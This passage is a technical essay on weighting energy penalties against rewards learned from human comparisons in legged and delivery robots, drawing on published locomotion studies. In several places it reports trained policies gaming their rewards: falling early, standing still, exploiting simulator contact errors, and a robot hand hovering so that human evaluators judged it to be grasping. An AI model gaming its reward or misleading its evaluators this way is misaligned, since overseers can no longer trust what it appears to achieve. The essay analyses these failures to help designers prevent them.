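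The flattening would make λ even harder to interpret. At α = 1, it shrinks a 2-unit gap between raw scores to 1.52 if the scores are −1 and 1, but to 0.035 if they are 2 and 4. A preference of the same strength can therefore outweigh 43 times as much energy in the first case as in the second. Where a pair of clips falls on the curve depends on R's arbitrary zero point.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in training image generators, between a Bradley-Terry reward and a checklist of 0-or-1 items, and calls the weight between them "extremely hard to tune". It instead normalises each reward within each group of attempts at the same prompt before adding them. Applying this to energy would mean having no fixed penalty per joule. If energy use varies by 100 J in one group and by 2 J in another, both spreads count equally after normalisation, so the penalty per joule is fifty times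 as large in the second group.

### When falling over pays

R's zero point does not affect the ranking of policies as long as every training episode has the same number of steps. Adding a constant c to the reward at each step then adds the same amount to every return.

But many tasks end when the robot succeeds or fails. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a small grid world where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points per step doesn't change any Bradley-Terry prediction for segments of equal length, but the agent now earns 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. They also found that, without a special correction, the standard method performed very badly in grid worlds with episodes of varying length, with both real and synthetic human preferences. *Influencing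 Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also describes policies that endlessly avoid the end of the task after training on a poorly learned reward.

An energy penalty pushes in the opposite direction. Suppose the delivery robot takes 50 steps a second in 20-second episodes that end early if it falls. The software keeps normalising R to an average of zero over recent behaviour, so even a robot that walks well averages about zero. Its motors draw 100 W, or 2 J per step, so at λ = 0.05 the penalty is 0.1 per step. Walking for the full 1,000 steps gives a total of about −100, while falling after one second gives about −5. With a discount factor of 0.99 the totals are about −10 and −4, so falling still scores higher, unless R is low enough for the fall itself to outweigh the smaller energy penalty.

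Christiano and colleagues avoided the issue by removing variable-length episodes. In the robot tasks, they replaced the rule that ends an episode after a fall with a penalty in the task's true reward, which the system had to learn from comparisons. They explained that the ending itself reveals information about the task. Knox and colleagues suspect that the zero-point problem also helps explain why fixed-length episodes are so common in this field. Fixed-length episodes take more computing time, because the simulator has to keep running while the robot lies on the ground.

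### Survival bonuses, clipping and other repairs

The usual repair is a survival bonus, a fixed amount that the robot earns for every step before the episode ends. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Efficient Locomotion via Learned Gait Transitions*, trained a Unitree A1 with a hand-written reward, without human comparisons:

reward = 3 − 1 × (relative speed error)² − 0.37 × (cost of transport)

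The episode ends if the robot falls, and the 3 is meant to keep training from producing a policy that ends episodes early. With perfect speed tracking, the reward stays positive until the cost of transport exceeds about 8.

With a learned reward, adding the bonus means choosing by hand the constant that the comparisons left undetermined, and the bonus can be too large as well as too small. Under the formula of Yang and colleagues, a robot that stands still has a relative speed error of 1, so it keeps about 2 of its 3 points, minus the energy it needs to stay upright. This hardly mattered in their system, because a separate controller tracked the commanded speed whatever gait the policy chose. A policy that controls the joints directly could stand still, and whether walking would earn more reward depends on λ. The bonus also causes trouble if the episode ends when the delivery robot hands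 over the parcel, because the robot can collect more reward by wandering around the driveway instead.

A one-off reward for delivery could fix the wandering, but its size must also suit the scale of R. *Text2Touch* (2025) reports this problem with a robot hand trained on rewards written by a language model. Those rewards varied so widely in scale that a fixed success bonus could hamper learning. Training could succeed only when the language model was able to scale the bonus, along with a penalty for ending early, to match the rest of its formula.

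*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows how strongly ending an episode early can, by itself, affect training. An expert can stop the robot, which ends the episode, and the robot is meant to learn from these stops while staying close to an existing policy. Even when the researchers set the reward for avoiding stops to zero, the robot learned to avoid them, because a stop cut off all its later rewards, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers fixed this by treating a stop as a truncation, so the episode ends but the algorithm still counts the return it would have expected afterwards. For a walking robot, truncation would remove the incentive to fall early. However, if the simulator always resets after a fall, the algorithm has no data from a robot lying on the ground, and its estimate of the return after a fall may be poor.

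Another common fix is to clip the reward at zero. LeggedGym-Ex, a framework for training legged robots, has an option called only_positive_rewards, which is on by default in its settings file, *legged_robot_config.py*. The option replaces a negative total reward at any step with zero, so the robot can no longer avoid negative rewards by falling early. It comes from an earlier framework, legged_gym, and both frameworks use hand-written rewards.

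Clipping the total reward at zero removes the penalty for using more energy once the total reaches zero. Suppose R is 1 per step and λ is 0.05. The total is then zero whether the robot uses 20 J or 60 J in a step, so a robot that thrashes early in training gets no credit for thrashing less until it uses under 20 J. Clipping can also favour short bursts of effort. Over two steps, using 16 J each time gives a reward of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, while using 4 J and then 60 J gives 0.8 + 0 = 0.8, which is twice the reward for twice the energy. Without clipping, the burst would give −1.2. Bursts are particularly undesirable because heat in a motor grows roughly with the square of its torque. And if R averages zero, subtracting energy makes the total negative on average, so clipping could set the reward to zero on most steps.

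*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) applies a stricter rule to a hand-written reward, requiring every term to be non-negative. The training method multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks when the robot violates a safety constraint. A penalty on joint power would shrink too, so the robot would be penalized less for using power when it broke a constraint. If the factor is 0.5, for instance, a penalty of 3 becomes 1.5. The designer can instead give a bonus that shrinks towards zero as power rises. That removes the perverse incentive, but a bonus that can't go below zero has to flatten out eventually, so the reward lost for each extra joule depends on how many the robot is already using.

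### Tuning by trial

An engineer might reply that this matters little in practice, because you can train the robot with several values of λ, watch the results and keep the best one without knowing what λ means.

*Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) provides decent evidence for this view. It tested many weights in hand-written rewards for simulated arm movements. In a task where the arm had to react to one of several signals, any success bonus from 0.5 to 100 gave 100% accuracy, and changing the weight on distance across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference. But those runs had no penalty on effort. When the reward included one, too large a weight on that penalty made the arm fail the task, and the range of weights that worked depended on the formula for effort.

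A designer who freezes R can reasonably rely on a tuned λ. Yang and colleagues used the same three weights in all their experiments, which worked partly because their hand-written terms never changed scale. A learned reward does change scale when the company hires more careful raters, collects another thousand comparisons or alters the normalisation, and the same λ then makes a different trade-off between energy and the learned reward. The designer has to retune λ but may not notice, because its value in the settings file hasn't changed.

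The engineer also needs a standard for "best", and task success is too coarse. In the doorstep example, motions A and B both get the parcel to the door, so the success rate would be the same for any λ between 0.02 and 0.08, even though within that range the robot switches from the motion that 88% of customers prefer to the one that 12% prefer. If the engineer judges by eye how much awkwardness a longer battery life is worth, the trade-off comes from the engineer and not from the customers, who answered a question that didn't mention energy.

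Comparisons could reveal how much people value saving energy if people knew how much energy each motion used. Suppose their choices depended on (V − pE)/s, where p is the value they place on saving a joule. The fitting step would recover V/s and p/s, so the right energy weight on the scale of the fitted R would be p/s. More careful raters would raise R and the weight by the same factor, so the noise s would no longer affect which motion scores highest. According to *The Missing Coefficients*, this works with several reward components only if the pairs people compare differ in enough independent ways to separate the components. Clips that don't show energy use can't meet that condition for E, no matter how many clips customers watch.

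## Walking robots as the energy weight rises

The clearest evidence of what happens when the energy weight is too low or too high comes from walking robots, because several groups have trained the same robot at different weights. Researchers wrote all the task rewards in this section by hand, mostly as scores for moving at a commanded speed, rather than learning them from people's comparisons of clips. Applying these results to the delivery robot's learned reward is therefore an inference.

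### Tapping and bouncing without an energy term

In their 2021 work on gaits, Fu and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree A1 with this reward at each step:

reward = 20v* − 20|v − v*| − u² − ω² − 0.04P

Here v is the forward speed and v* is the target speed, both in metres per second; u is the sideways speed; ω is the turning rate; and P is the motors' mechanical power in watts. The first term, 20v*, is a survival bonus.

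Each of three target speeds had its own policy, trained with the same reward weights and no instructions about how to move the legs. At 0.375 m/s the robot learned to walk, putting its feet down one at a time. At 0.9 m/s it trotted, with diagonally opposite legs landing together. At 1.5 m/s it bounced, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each cycle. The same gaits appeared on the real robot, and horses and sheep go through a similar sequence as they speed up.

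When Fu and colleagues removed the power term, all the policies learned to tap the robot's feet rapidly on the ground. One simulated robot fell off the terrain after four seconds. The researchers say such rapid joint movements can burn out the motors and don't transfer to real hardware. Nothing else in the reward discourages tapping, since many tiny steps can match a target speed as well as a few long ones. But even with the power term, all ten runs produced unnatural, unstable gaits when the training ground was perfectly flat instead of slightly uneven.

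Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, wanted one policy for all speeds. They found that a fixed weight on power usually works only in a narrow range of speeds, because power itself varies so much with speed. Fu and colleagues had also struggled with this. Their first attempt at a single policy learned only to walk and trot, and trotting wastes energy at high speed. Liang and colleagues therefore divided power by speed. For movement in a straight line, the main part of their reward is

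reward = exp(−4(v − v*)²) + α exp(−C/1000)

where C is the energy used per metre, in joules, and α is the weight. (The full version also scores turning, and multiplies everything by a factor that shrinks when the robot collides with things or moves abruptly.) Since α multiplies a bonus for low energy use and not the energy itself, its values aren't comparable with the 0.04 above.

Liang and colleagues' robot, a Unitree Go1, bounced at every speed when the energy weight α was 0. At α = 0.5 it still used much more energy per metre than at 1.0. At 1.0 it walked at low speeds, trotted from about 1.1 m/s, and from about 1.7 m/s trotted with all four feet briefly in the air. When commanded to follow a semicircle with a radius of 2 m in simulation, it also drifted off course considerably more slowly at α = 1.0 than at 0, because it made fewer movements unrelated to the command. So a moderate energy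 term can improve performance on the task as well as save energy.

The delivery robot may need this help less than a robot trained on a hand-written score for speed, which does not discourage tapping or bouncing. Customers can see both in a two-second clip and would presumably dislike them, so a reward learned from customers' preferences should already discourage them.

### A gradual trade-off on a small robot

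In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023) compared eight weights for an energy term that estimates the power a small open-source robot's motors lose to friction and heat. They tested the trained policies in simulation for five seconds at 1.5 m/s, the highest commanded speed.

| Energy weight | Power (W) | Saving | Speed error (m/s) |
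|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | – | 0.079 |
| 0.1 | 16.2 | 8% | 0.083 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 23% | 0.092 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 32% | 0.121 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 38% | 0.141 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 42% | 0.145 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 56% | 0.198 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 69% | 0.275 |

Raising the energy weight from 0 to 1 saved 4 W and added only 0.013 m/s to the speed error, well within the noise. Raising it from 4 to 10 saved 2.5 W but added 0.053 m/s. Aractingi and colleagues recommend weights of 3 to 4, which cut power by more than 30% and make speed tracking slightly less accurate. Part of the saving probably came from posture, because the robot's body rose by about 2 cm as the energy weight went from 0 to 10, and standing on straighter legs takes less torque.

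They also tried the more usual approach of penalising torque, joint velocity and joint acceleration separately. The resulting policy used 15.5 W with a speed error of 0.122 m/s. The policy with a power weight of 2 had almost the same error but used 12.0 W.

The paper's text says that training fails at energy weights above 10, but its table includes a policy trained at 20. That policy's speed error was 0.275 m/s, while a robot standing still would have an error of 1.5 m/s, so the robot clearly moved. Perhaps most runs at that weight failed, or the gait was unusable for other reasons.

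### When standing still pays better

Fu and colleagues don't say how high their energy weight could go before standing still paid better than walking, but their formula implies an answer. A robot that stands with motionless joints has zero mechanical power. It loses 20v* for missing the target speed and gains 20v* as a survival bonus, so its reward is exactly zero. A robot that tracks the target perfectly and uses C joules per metre has a power of Cv*, so its reward is

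20v* − 0.04Cv* = (20 − 0.04C)v*

This is positive only if C is below 500 J per metre, whatever the target speed. The paper lists the energy needed to move one metre as 30.7 for walking, 41.2 for trotting and 90.7 for bouncing. It gives no unit, but if these are joules, all three gaits are far below the limit, and the power penalty cancels only 6% to 18% of what the robot gains by moving.

Even so, around epoch 500 of 15,000 the robot had learned to stand still with minimal energy use, and it started to move forward only after that. Standing earned much less than walking under this reward function, but it was easier to learn.

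In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the robot was in some cases still standing in place at the end of training. At α = 1.5 it moved at lower commanded speeds but stopped when the command was above 1.9 m/s. The exponential speed score may explain why it stopped instead of slowing down. If the command is 2 m/s, a robot moving at 1 m/s has a speed score of only 0.018 out of 1, so slowing down loses nearly as much as stopping. The energy bonus is at most α. Leaving aside the factor for abrupt movement, saving energy therefore can't make up for losing the whole speed score when α is 1, but it can when α is 1.5. This fits the researchers' advice to keep the weight on energy comparable to the weight on motion.

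Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, rewarded a small four-legged robot called Minitaur for the distance it covered, in metres, minus 0.008 times the energy it used, in joules. They used that weight in every experiment without tuning it, because learning worked with a wide range of weights. Most training runs produced a gallop. On the real robot, the learned gallop used 35% less power than one that experts had designed by hand, at about the same speed.

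The robustness is surprising, because under this reward moving scores higher than standing only if it uses less than 125 J per metre. The real robot's gallop used 189 W at 1.18 m/s, or 160 J per metre. The reward may have counted less energy than the power measurements did, since braking at one joint can offset work at another in the reward, and the simulated gallop may have used less energy than the real one. Tan and colleagues don't report which weights they tried, so their result doesn't show how far the weight could rise before the robot stopped.

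A robot can also learn to stand still when its reward has no energy term. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion*, Coholich, Murtaza and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to step on a sequence of targets. Their reward also favoured smooth motion, not slipping, and keeping each foot on its last target until the next step. A robot that never moves earns the maximum reward for all three, so they added a reward for swinging the legs. The delivery robot could have the same problem if its customers care a lot about smoothness and caution, since standing still on the path looks both smooth and cautious. Lowering λ would then do little to get it moving.

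### Why the change can be sudden

In the Solo12 results, a slightly higher energy weight appears to produce a slightly slower robot, as designers might expect. But with a weighted sum, a small increase in the weight can also cause a switch to a very different policy, with nothing in between.

Suppose the delivery robot has three options at a flight of steps. It can climb briskly, which scores R = 10 and uses 100 J, climb slowly, which scores 5 and uses 50 J, or stay at the bottom, which scores 2 and uses no energy. Brisk climbing has the highest combined reward R − λE when λ is below 0.08, and staying at the bottom has the highest when λ is above 0.08. At exactly 0.08, both have a combined reward of 2 and slow climbing has 1. No value of λ makes slow climbing the best option, because it uses half as much energy as brisk climbing but gains less than half as much score over staying at the bottom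 (3 compared with 8). If slow climbing scored 7 instead of 5, it would be best for any λ between 0.06 and 0.10.

Fu and colleagues' figures make a more realistic example. Suppose that the target speed is 1.5 m/s and the robot can choose between the three gaits they measured, at the speeds it actually reached, or stand still. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but its reward formula gives the best choice at each weight on power:

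| Energy weight | Best choice | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.10 | bounce | 1.44 |
| 0.10 to 0.42 | trot | 0.97 |
| 0.42 to 0.65 | walk | 0.35 |
| above 0.65 | stand | 0 |

Within each range, the weight doesn't change which gait is best. At a weight of 0.42, a tiny increase cuts the speed by almost two thirds. Training a new policy at each weight would probably produce other gaits and speeds, so the real jumps would be smaller. But a robot has a limited number of stable gaits, so some jumps would probably remain.

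In *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026) measured a sudden change of this kind. Their robot, DoubleBee, has two wheels and two propellers instead of legs. It balances on the wheels and uses the propellers to help lift itself over steps, which takes a lot of power. In simulation, it climbed at least one 6 cm step in 53% of attempts with no energy penalty and in 40% at a penalty weight of 4. The rate stayed at about 40% up to a weight of 6, then fell to 12% at 8. They trained only one policy at each weight, so the exact location of the drop is uncertain.

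Among attempts in which the robot climbed exactly one step, average energy use fell steadily from 740 J with no penalty to 505 J at a weight of 8. A designer looking only at these figures would have concluded that 8 was the best weight and missed the collapse in the success rate. Averaging over all attempts would also be misleading, because a robot that rarely climbs uses little energy. For this reason, Li and colleagues compared attempts with the same number of steps and reported the success rate separately.

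Training can also make the change sudden. A robot with thrashing legs can cut its energy penalty right away by moving them less, but to get a large speed reward it has to coordinate a dozen joints over many steps without falling. In most of these systems, standing is also close to where training begins. The policies of Aractingi and colleagues and of Fu and colleagues output small adjustments to a standing pose, so the robot stands when the network's outputs are near zero. Once it is standing, small exploratory leg movements use energy and risk a fall before they produce useful forward movement.

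The robot can therefore get stuck standing at a weight where walking would still earn more reward. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 32 kg. They write that low penalties on joint torque and velocity lead to unnatural motion, while high ones lead to standing. They attribute the standing to a local minimum, meaning a policy that no small change can improve, though a larger change could.

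### Putting effort off

An energy term can also make a robot wait. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) gave the robot ANYmal six seconds to reach a target one to five metres away. They rewarded it only for its position in the last second, so that it could choose its own route, speed and gait, but penalised torque, abrupt movement and collisions throughout. The robot learned to stand and wait, then run to the target at the last moment.

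It waited because of the discount factor γ. The reward for arriving comes at a fixed time, so waiting doesn't reduce it, but discounting reduces the penalty for energy used later. Suppose the delivery robot has five seconds to cover 5 m, takes 50 steps a second and has γ = 0.99. If it walks the whole way at 100 W, it uses 500 J, or 184 after discounting. If it stands for half the time and then runs at 400 W, it uses 1,000 J, or 163 after discounting. Waiting and then running therefore earns a higher reward, although it uses twice as much energy. A higher λ doesn't help, because it multiplies both discounted totals by the same number.

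Rudin and colleagues note that real energy use should be optimised without discounting, but their training algorithm needs γ below 1 for stability. They added a small stalling penalty instead:

−1 per step if the robot is slower than 0.1 m/s and more than 0.5 m from the target, otherwise 0

This penalty depends on speed rather than progress, so a robot could in principle avoid it by pacing back and forth. The paper doesn't report that happening.

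A robot trained with this method jumped gaps of up to 1.2 m in simulation, while one trained to follow a commanded speed managed 0.15 m. At low speeds, the first robot also had lower squared torque per metre, which the researchers used as a proxy for energy. One reason may be that saving effort doesn't reduce the reward for arriving, as long as the robot still arrives on time. However, training was less stable, and changing only the random seed sometimes made it fail.

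The delivery robot will wait like this only if its main reward comes at a fixed time. If it gets a bonus whenever it reaches the door, waiting shrinks the bonus as well as the energy penalty, so setting off late has no advantage. If each second of good walking scores higher than standing, based on customers' comparisons, the robot also loses some of R by waiting. But a maker who sets a delivery deadline and gives the reward only then would recreate the conditions of Rudin and colleagues' experiment.

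### Raising the weight gradually

To keep a robot from learning to just stand still, designers often start training with weak penalties and strengthen them later. Hwangbo and colleagues multiplied every penalty not directly related to the task by a factor k, which started at 0.3. After each round of training they replaced k with k^0.997, which moves it slowly towards 1. It reaches 0.41 after 100 rounds, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The robot learned first to move at the commanded speed and then to do so with less effort. They recommend a starting value low enough to keep the robot from standing still, and say that this problem becomes apparent within about the first hundred rounds.

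The resulting policy used 23% to 36% less torque than two gaits from the best existing controller for the same robot, partly because it walked with straighter knees. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule, since the whole control method was different.

Aractingi and colleagues tested a schedule separately, raising the factor on all their penalties from 0 to 1 during training because the robot otherwise tended to stand still. Without the schedule, the robot learned more slowly, results varied more between runs, and the final reward was lower. It kept the penalties low but tracked the commanded speed poorly. A robot trained on speed alone tracked it very well but did badly on the penalties. Each result is an average of three runs. The evidence for scheduling the energy weight specifically is indirect, because the schedule covered penalties on posture, foot movement and smoothness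 as well as power.

A schedule can't fix a final weight that is too high. By the end of training, the robot is optimising the same reward it would have had without the schedule, so if standing still is the best policy under that reward, a long enough training run will tend towards it. Li and colleagues trained their robot without an energy penalty until it could climb, then continued training copies of that policy, each with a different energy weight. Although every copy started out able to climb, the robot trained with a weight of 8 failed to clear a single step in most attempts. They applied the full penalty at once, so a gradual increase might have gone somewhat better.

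*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach. Choi, Kim and Kim trained a Unitree G1 humanoid with an extra penalty on the motors' positive work, which they applied at the start and then faded out. At the same time, they tilted gravity in the simulator by up to 5°, as if the robot were walking downhill, and gave the robot a bonus for moving forward within a range of speeds, but none for standing still. After all three had faded to zero, the robot kept training on an ordinary reward that included a penalty on effort.

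Across five runs, the final policies' cost of transport was 7% lower than the baseline at 0.5 m/s and 15% lower at 2 m/s. On the real robot, the reduction was 16% for policies that had also learned from recordings of people walking. Without the recordings it was 4.5%, which is within the variation between trials. An early energy penalty therefore doesn't have to make the robot stand still, as long as walking is easy enough to learn at the same time. Choi and colleagues warn that effort penalties can worsen task performance if they are too strong. Some designs, such as ECO and *LoComposition*, limit energy with a constraint instead of a penalty.

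Learning the reward from people is another reason to start with a low λ. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, people compare clips of the robot's own behaviour during training. If an early energy penalty makes the delivery robot stand still, customers will see pairs of clips of a standing robot and mostly answer that they are tied or that they can't tell. Those answers provide little information about walking, so the learned reward does little to encourage it. With a low λ at first, the robot moves around more, which gives customers something to compare.

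Normalising R during training could cancel the schedule, though, because it can make each joule count for less relative to R as the robot learns to walk reliably. If normalisation alone cuts the weight of each joule by three quarters, as in the earlier example, energy ends up counting slightly less than it did at the start, even though λ has risen from 30% of its final value to 100%.

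## How an energy term can distort the learned reward

An energy term can lead a robot to move in ways customers dislike while still delivering every parcel. This can go unnoticed for much longer than a robot standing still, because the delivery rate looks fine. The distortion can arise from penalising effort that the learned reward already penalises, drawing the policy towards motions missing from the human comparisons, or measuring something other than the energy the battery supplies. The third problem has appeared in simulations with hand-written objectives, while the case for the first two rests mostly on argument.

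### Charging twice for the same effort

Customers can't observe energy use directly, but they can see stamping feet, jerky starts and legs that swing higher than necessary, all of which tend to use extra energy. If customers mark such motion down because it looks wasteful, and fitting captures this preference, the learned reward already includes a penalty for energy use. A designer who then adds the full energy penalty through λ penalizes the same energy use twice.

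Suppose the delivery robot can climb a doorstep with a high, sure step or a low shuffle. Ignoring energy, customers value the high step 1.5 units more. It uses 50 J more, and they value each joule saved at 0.02 units, so the extra energy reduces its advantage by 1 unit, to 0.5. A well-fitted R already includes this reduction. Adding an energy term with λ = 0.02 subtracts the same 1 unit again, which puts the high step 0.5 behind, so the robot learns to shuffle even though customers prefer the high step.

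Some learned rewards are meant to cover energy. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, trained simulated robotic hands with a reward fitted to people's judgements of which of two clips looked more human-like. They expected human-like motion to be close to the motion that uses the least energy, and they describe the learned reward as approximating several principles, including low energy use, low friction and staying within joint limits. Their network received the commanded and actual joint angles, and the gap between them largely determines the torque, so it could in principle have learned to penalize effort. If it did, an added torque penalty would partly duplicate that.

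But raters may dislike wasteful-looking motion for reasons other than energy use. A customer may dislike stamping because it is noisy, while the maker dislikes it because it drains the battery. The reward should account for both problems, since they are separate and affect different people. Double counting occurs only if the raters have already penalized the energy use that the energy term penalizes. That seems more likely if they own the robot and pay for its electricity, or if they were instructed to prefer efficient motion, than if they meet the robot for a minute at the front door. The comparisons alone can't show which motive the raters had, because both lead to the same choices.

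Tuning λ by trial can also correct a uniform double penalty. If R already contains a penalty of q per joule and the intended penalty is p, the right weight is p − q, and a designer can find it without knowing q. But raters notice some kinds of effort and miss others. Suppose they penalize visible leg motion at 0.02 per joule but miss the heat in motors that hold a crouch. At λ = 0.02, the total penalty is 0.04 for a visible joule and 0.02 for a hidden one. A brisk walk that uses 50 J, all visible, then has a penalty of 2.0, while a crouched walk that uses 80 J, all hidden, has a penalty of 1.6. If customers otherwise like the two equally, the robot learns the crouch and uses 60% more energy.

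Lowering λ to remove the double penalty makes this worse, since hidden energy use is then penalized even less. Raising λ above 0.033 restores the brisk walk, but visible effort is then penalized more than two and a half times as much as it should be. A better fix in this case would be an energy term that covers only the energy use raters can't see, such as the heat from holding torque.

### Motions that nobody compared

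People compare only a limited set of clips. The learned reward also scores motions unlike any in those clips, but no human comparisons support those scores.

Suppose customers have compared many clips of the delivery robot walking, but none in which it drags its hind legs. Dragging keeps the body level and its motion smooth, so R scores it 4, although customers who saw it would score it 1. Ordinary walking scores 5.

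| | R | Energy (J) | R − 0.02E | With the correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 5 | 200 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dragging | 4 | 60 | 2.8 | −0.2 |

Without an energy term, R's error of 3 units does no harm and the robot walks, but with λ = 0.02 the robot drags its legs. A robot trained on R alone can also exploit errors in R, but only errors large enough to make a bad motion score higher than the best good one. With an energy term, a low-energy motion can earn the highest total reward even if its score under R is mediocre, so smaller errors in R can change which motion the robot learns.

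Motions that use little energy can also be ones that only look right. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected results in machine learning, revisits the robot hand that hovered in front of a ball instead of grasping it. The researchers responded by adding visual cues that helped the human evaluators judge depth. Hovering presumably takes less effort than gripping and lifting, so an energy penalty would have made it even more rewarding relative to grasping.

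Scores can be unreliable even for motions that people did compare, because the scores depend on how often each motion appeared in the data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves this dependence for a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to unlimited data. The best fit reproduces each option's average win rate against the mix of options in the data, but not necessarily its win rate against each one. Changing the mix therefore changes the scores, unless people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

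In Xing's example, most raters prefer A to B, but B beats the worst option, C, by a much larger margin than A does. If all three options appear equally often, the best fit puts B above A by 0.12. If C appears a quarter as often as each of the others, the best fit puts A above B by 0.24, even though no rater has changed their mind about any pair. If A and B are two good ways to climb a step and C is a clumsy one that the robot gradually stops using, the learned ranking of A and B reverses as C becomes rarer in the clips. The total shift of about 0.35 equals the energy penalty on 7 J at λ = 0.05. So when the software refits R during training, an energy term can change R indirectly, by changing which motions people see.

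The proof covers only changes in how often behaviours already in the data appear, so it doesn't apply to the dragging robot. Munos and colleagues, who work on language models, propose an alternative, a model that takes both options as input and predicts which one people will choose. In the ideal case, its predictions don't depend on how often each behaviour appears in the data. For pairs that include a motion nobody has seen, its predictions would still be guesses.

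*REBEL* (Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues, 2023), a method for robots that learn from human preferences, addresses the same loop between policy and reward. The usual methods fit R without accounting for how the clips depend on the policy that trains on it. REBEL adds a penalty to the fitting step, proportional to the return that the best policy under R would earn from R. If two versions of R explain people's answers equally well, the fit favours the one with the lower return, which should discourage inflated scores. The paper reports that REBEL learned simulated locomotion from fewer samples than PEBBLE. With an energy term, though, the robot trains on R − λE, so the penalty would have to use the best policy under that combined reward. Otherwise it could lower the scores of energetic motions that the robot no longer makes and leave the score for dragging unchanged.

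Another approach is to trust R less where it is uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, shrinks the reward where several estimates of an action's value differ or annotators disagree. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds, with simulated annotators instead of people. In the dragging example, halving R from 4 to 2 would lower the total to 0.8, just below the 1.0 for walking. But this works only because the scores are positive. R's zero point is arbitrary, so the same comparisons could have produced scores of −1 for walking and −2 for dragging, and halving −2 raises it to −1. The method also assumes that large errors come with large disagreement, but networks trained on the same clips can make the same mistake.

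The dragging example is weaker if people keep comparing new clips during training, as in the method of Christiano and colleagues. They will soon see the dragging and mark it down, and the next version of R will reflect that. This should fix faults that people can see in a short clip. A designer who freezes R to keep λ's meaning fixed loses this correction, so the comparisons made before freezing should include clips from policies trained at several energy weights.

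Ding and colleagues did something similar without an energy term. They trained ten policies for each task, adding a training term that pushed the policies to differ, and people compared clips from the whole set. The resulting reward worked fairly well on four tasks not used to fit it. Raters found the hands more human-like with it in 25% of trials, less so in 13%, and were unsure in the rest. So a learned reward doesn't always fail outside its training data. Its only inputs, though, were a single hand's joint angles and commands during a third of a second, and new tasks probably involve mostly familiar finger movements.

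Variety among the clips has limits, though. In a task with a swinging cup, none of the policies moved in a human-like way, so raters had no good example to prefer and the researchers dropped the task.

### Energy that the formula gets wrong

If the energy term keeps the sign of mechanical power, it rewards the robot when its motors brake. With exact physics, a robot walking steadily on flat ground can't earn a net reward this way, because its motors' total work over a stride can't be negative. The robot ends each stride in the state it started in, so its motors can absorb only the energy they supplied, minus what friction and impacts turned into heat.

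A simulator advances in small time steps, and when a foot hits the ground, errors can push it back with more energy than it brought. If a motor absorbs the surplus, its work is negative, so a penalty on work rewards the robot for energy that the error created. In *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision*, Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used a hand-written reward to train a Unitree A1 to climb stairs. They penalised the absolute value of the work so that the policy could not gain reward from errors in the simulated contacts. They don't report having seen the exploit, so this may have been a precaution.

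As printed, the formula takes the absolute value of the total power over all joints. If a knee pushes with 100 W while a hip brakes with 100 W, the penalty is zero. Taking the absolute value at each joint before adding gives 200 W. Which result is closer to the robot's actual power use depends on whether its electronics can pass power from one motor to another.

Absolute values can cause a distortion of their own. Suppose a 20 kg delivery robot steps down 20 cm, which releases about 39 J. It can lower itself gently, with its motors as brakes, or land on stiff legs and let the impact absorb the energy. Ignoring heat in the motors, the three common formulas give:

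| | Gentle step | Hard landing |
|---|---|---|
| Signed work | −39 J | 0 |
| Negative values set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute value | 39 J | 0 |

At λ = 0.05, the signed formula scores the gentle step about 2 units higher than the hard landing, and the absolute value scores it lower by the same amount. Most customers would presumably prefer the gentle step, especially with something fragile in the parcel. If R scores the gentle step less than 2 units higher, using the absolute value to stop the robot from exploiting the simulator also teaches it to land hard on the steps.

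Simulated creatures have gained free energy in other ways. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from digital evolution, in which software copies and randomly varies the candidates that score best. In one case, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim in a simulator that used a simple method to calculate motion, with errors that grew when body parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

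In later work by Cheney and colleagues, a soft-robot simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between time steps, the simulator pushed them back out, and the resulting vibration moved the robots along. The researchers fixed this by raising the minimum body size, damping contacts with the ground and changing how the simulator chose its time step.

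A penalty on motor work would not have prevented either trick, because most of the energy came from the simulator rather than the creatures' joints. It could have favored the tricks, since swimming without them takes more motor work for the same speed.

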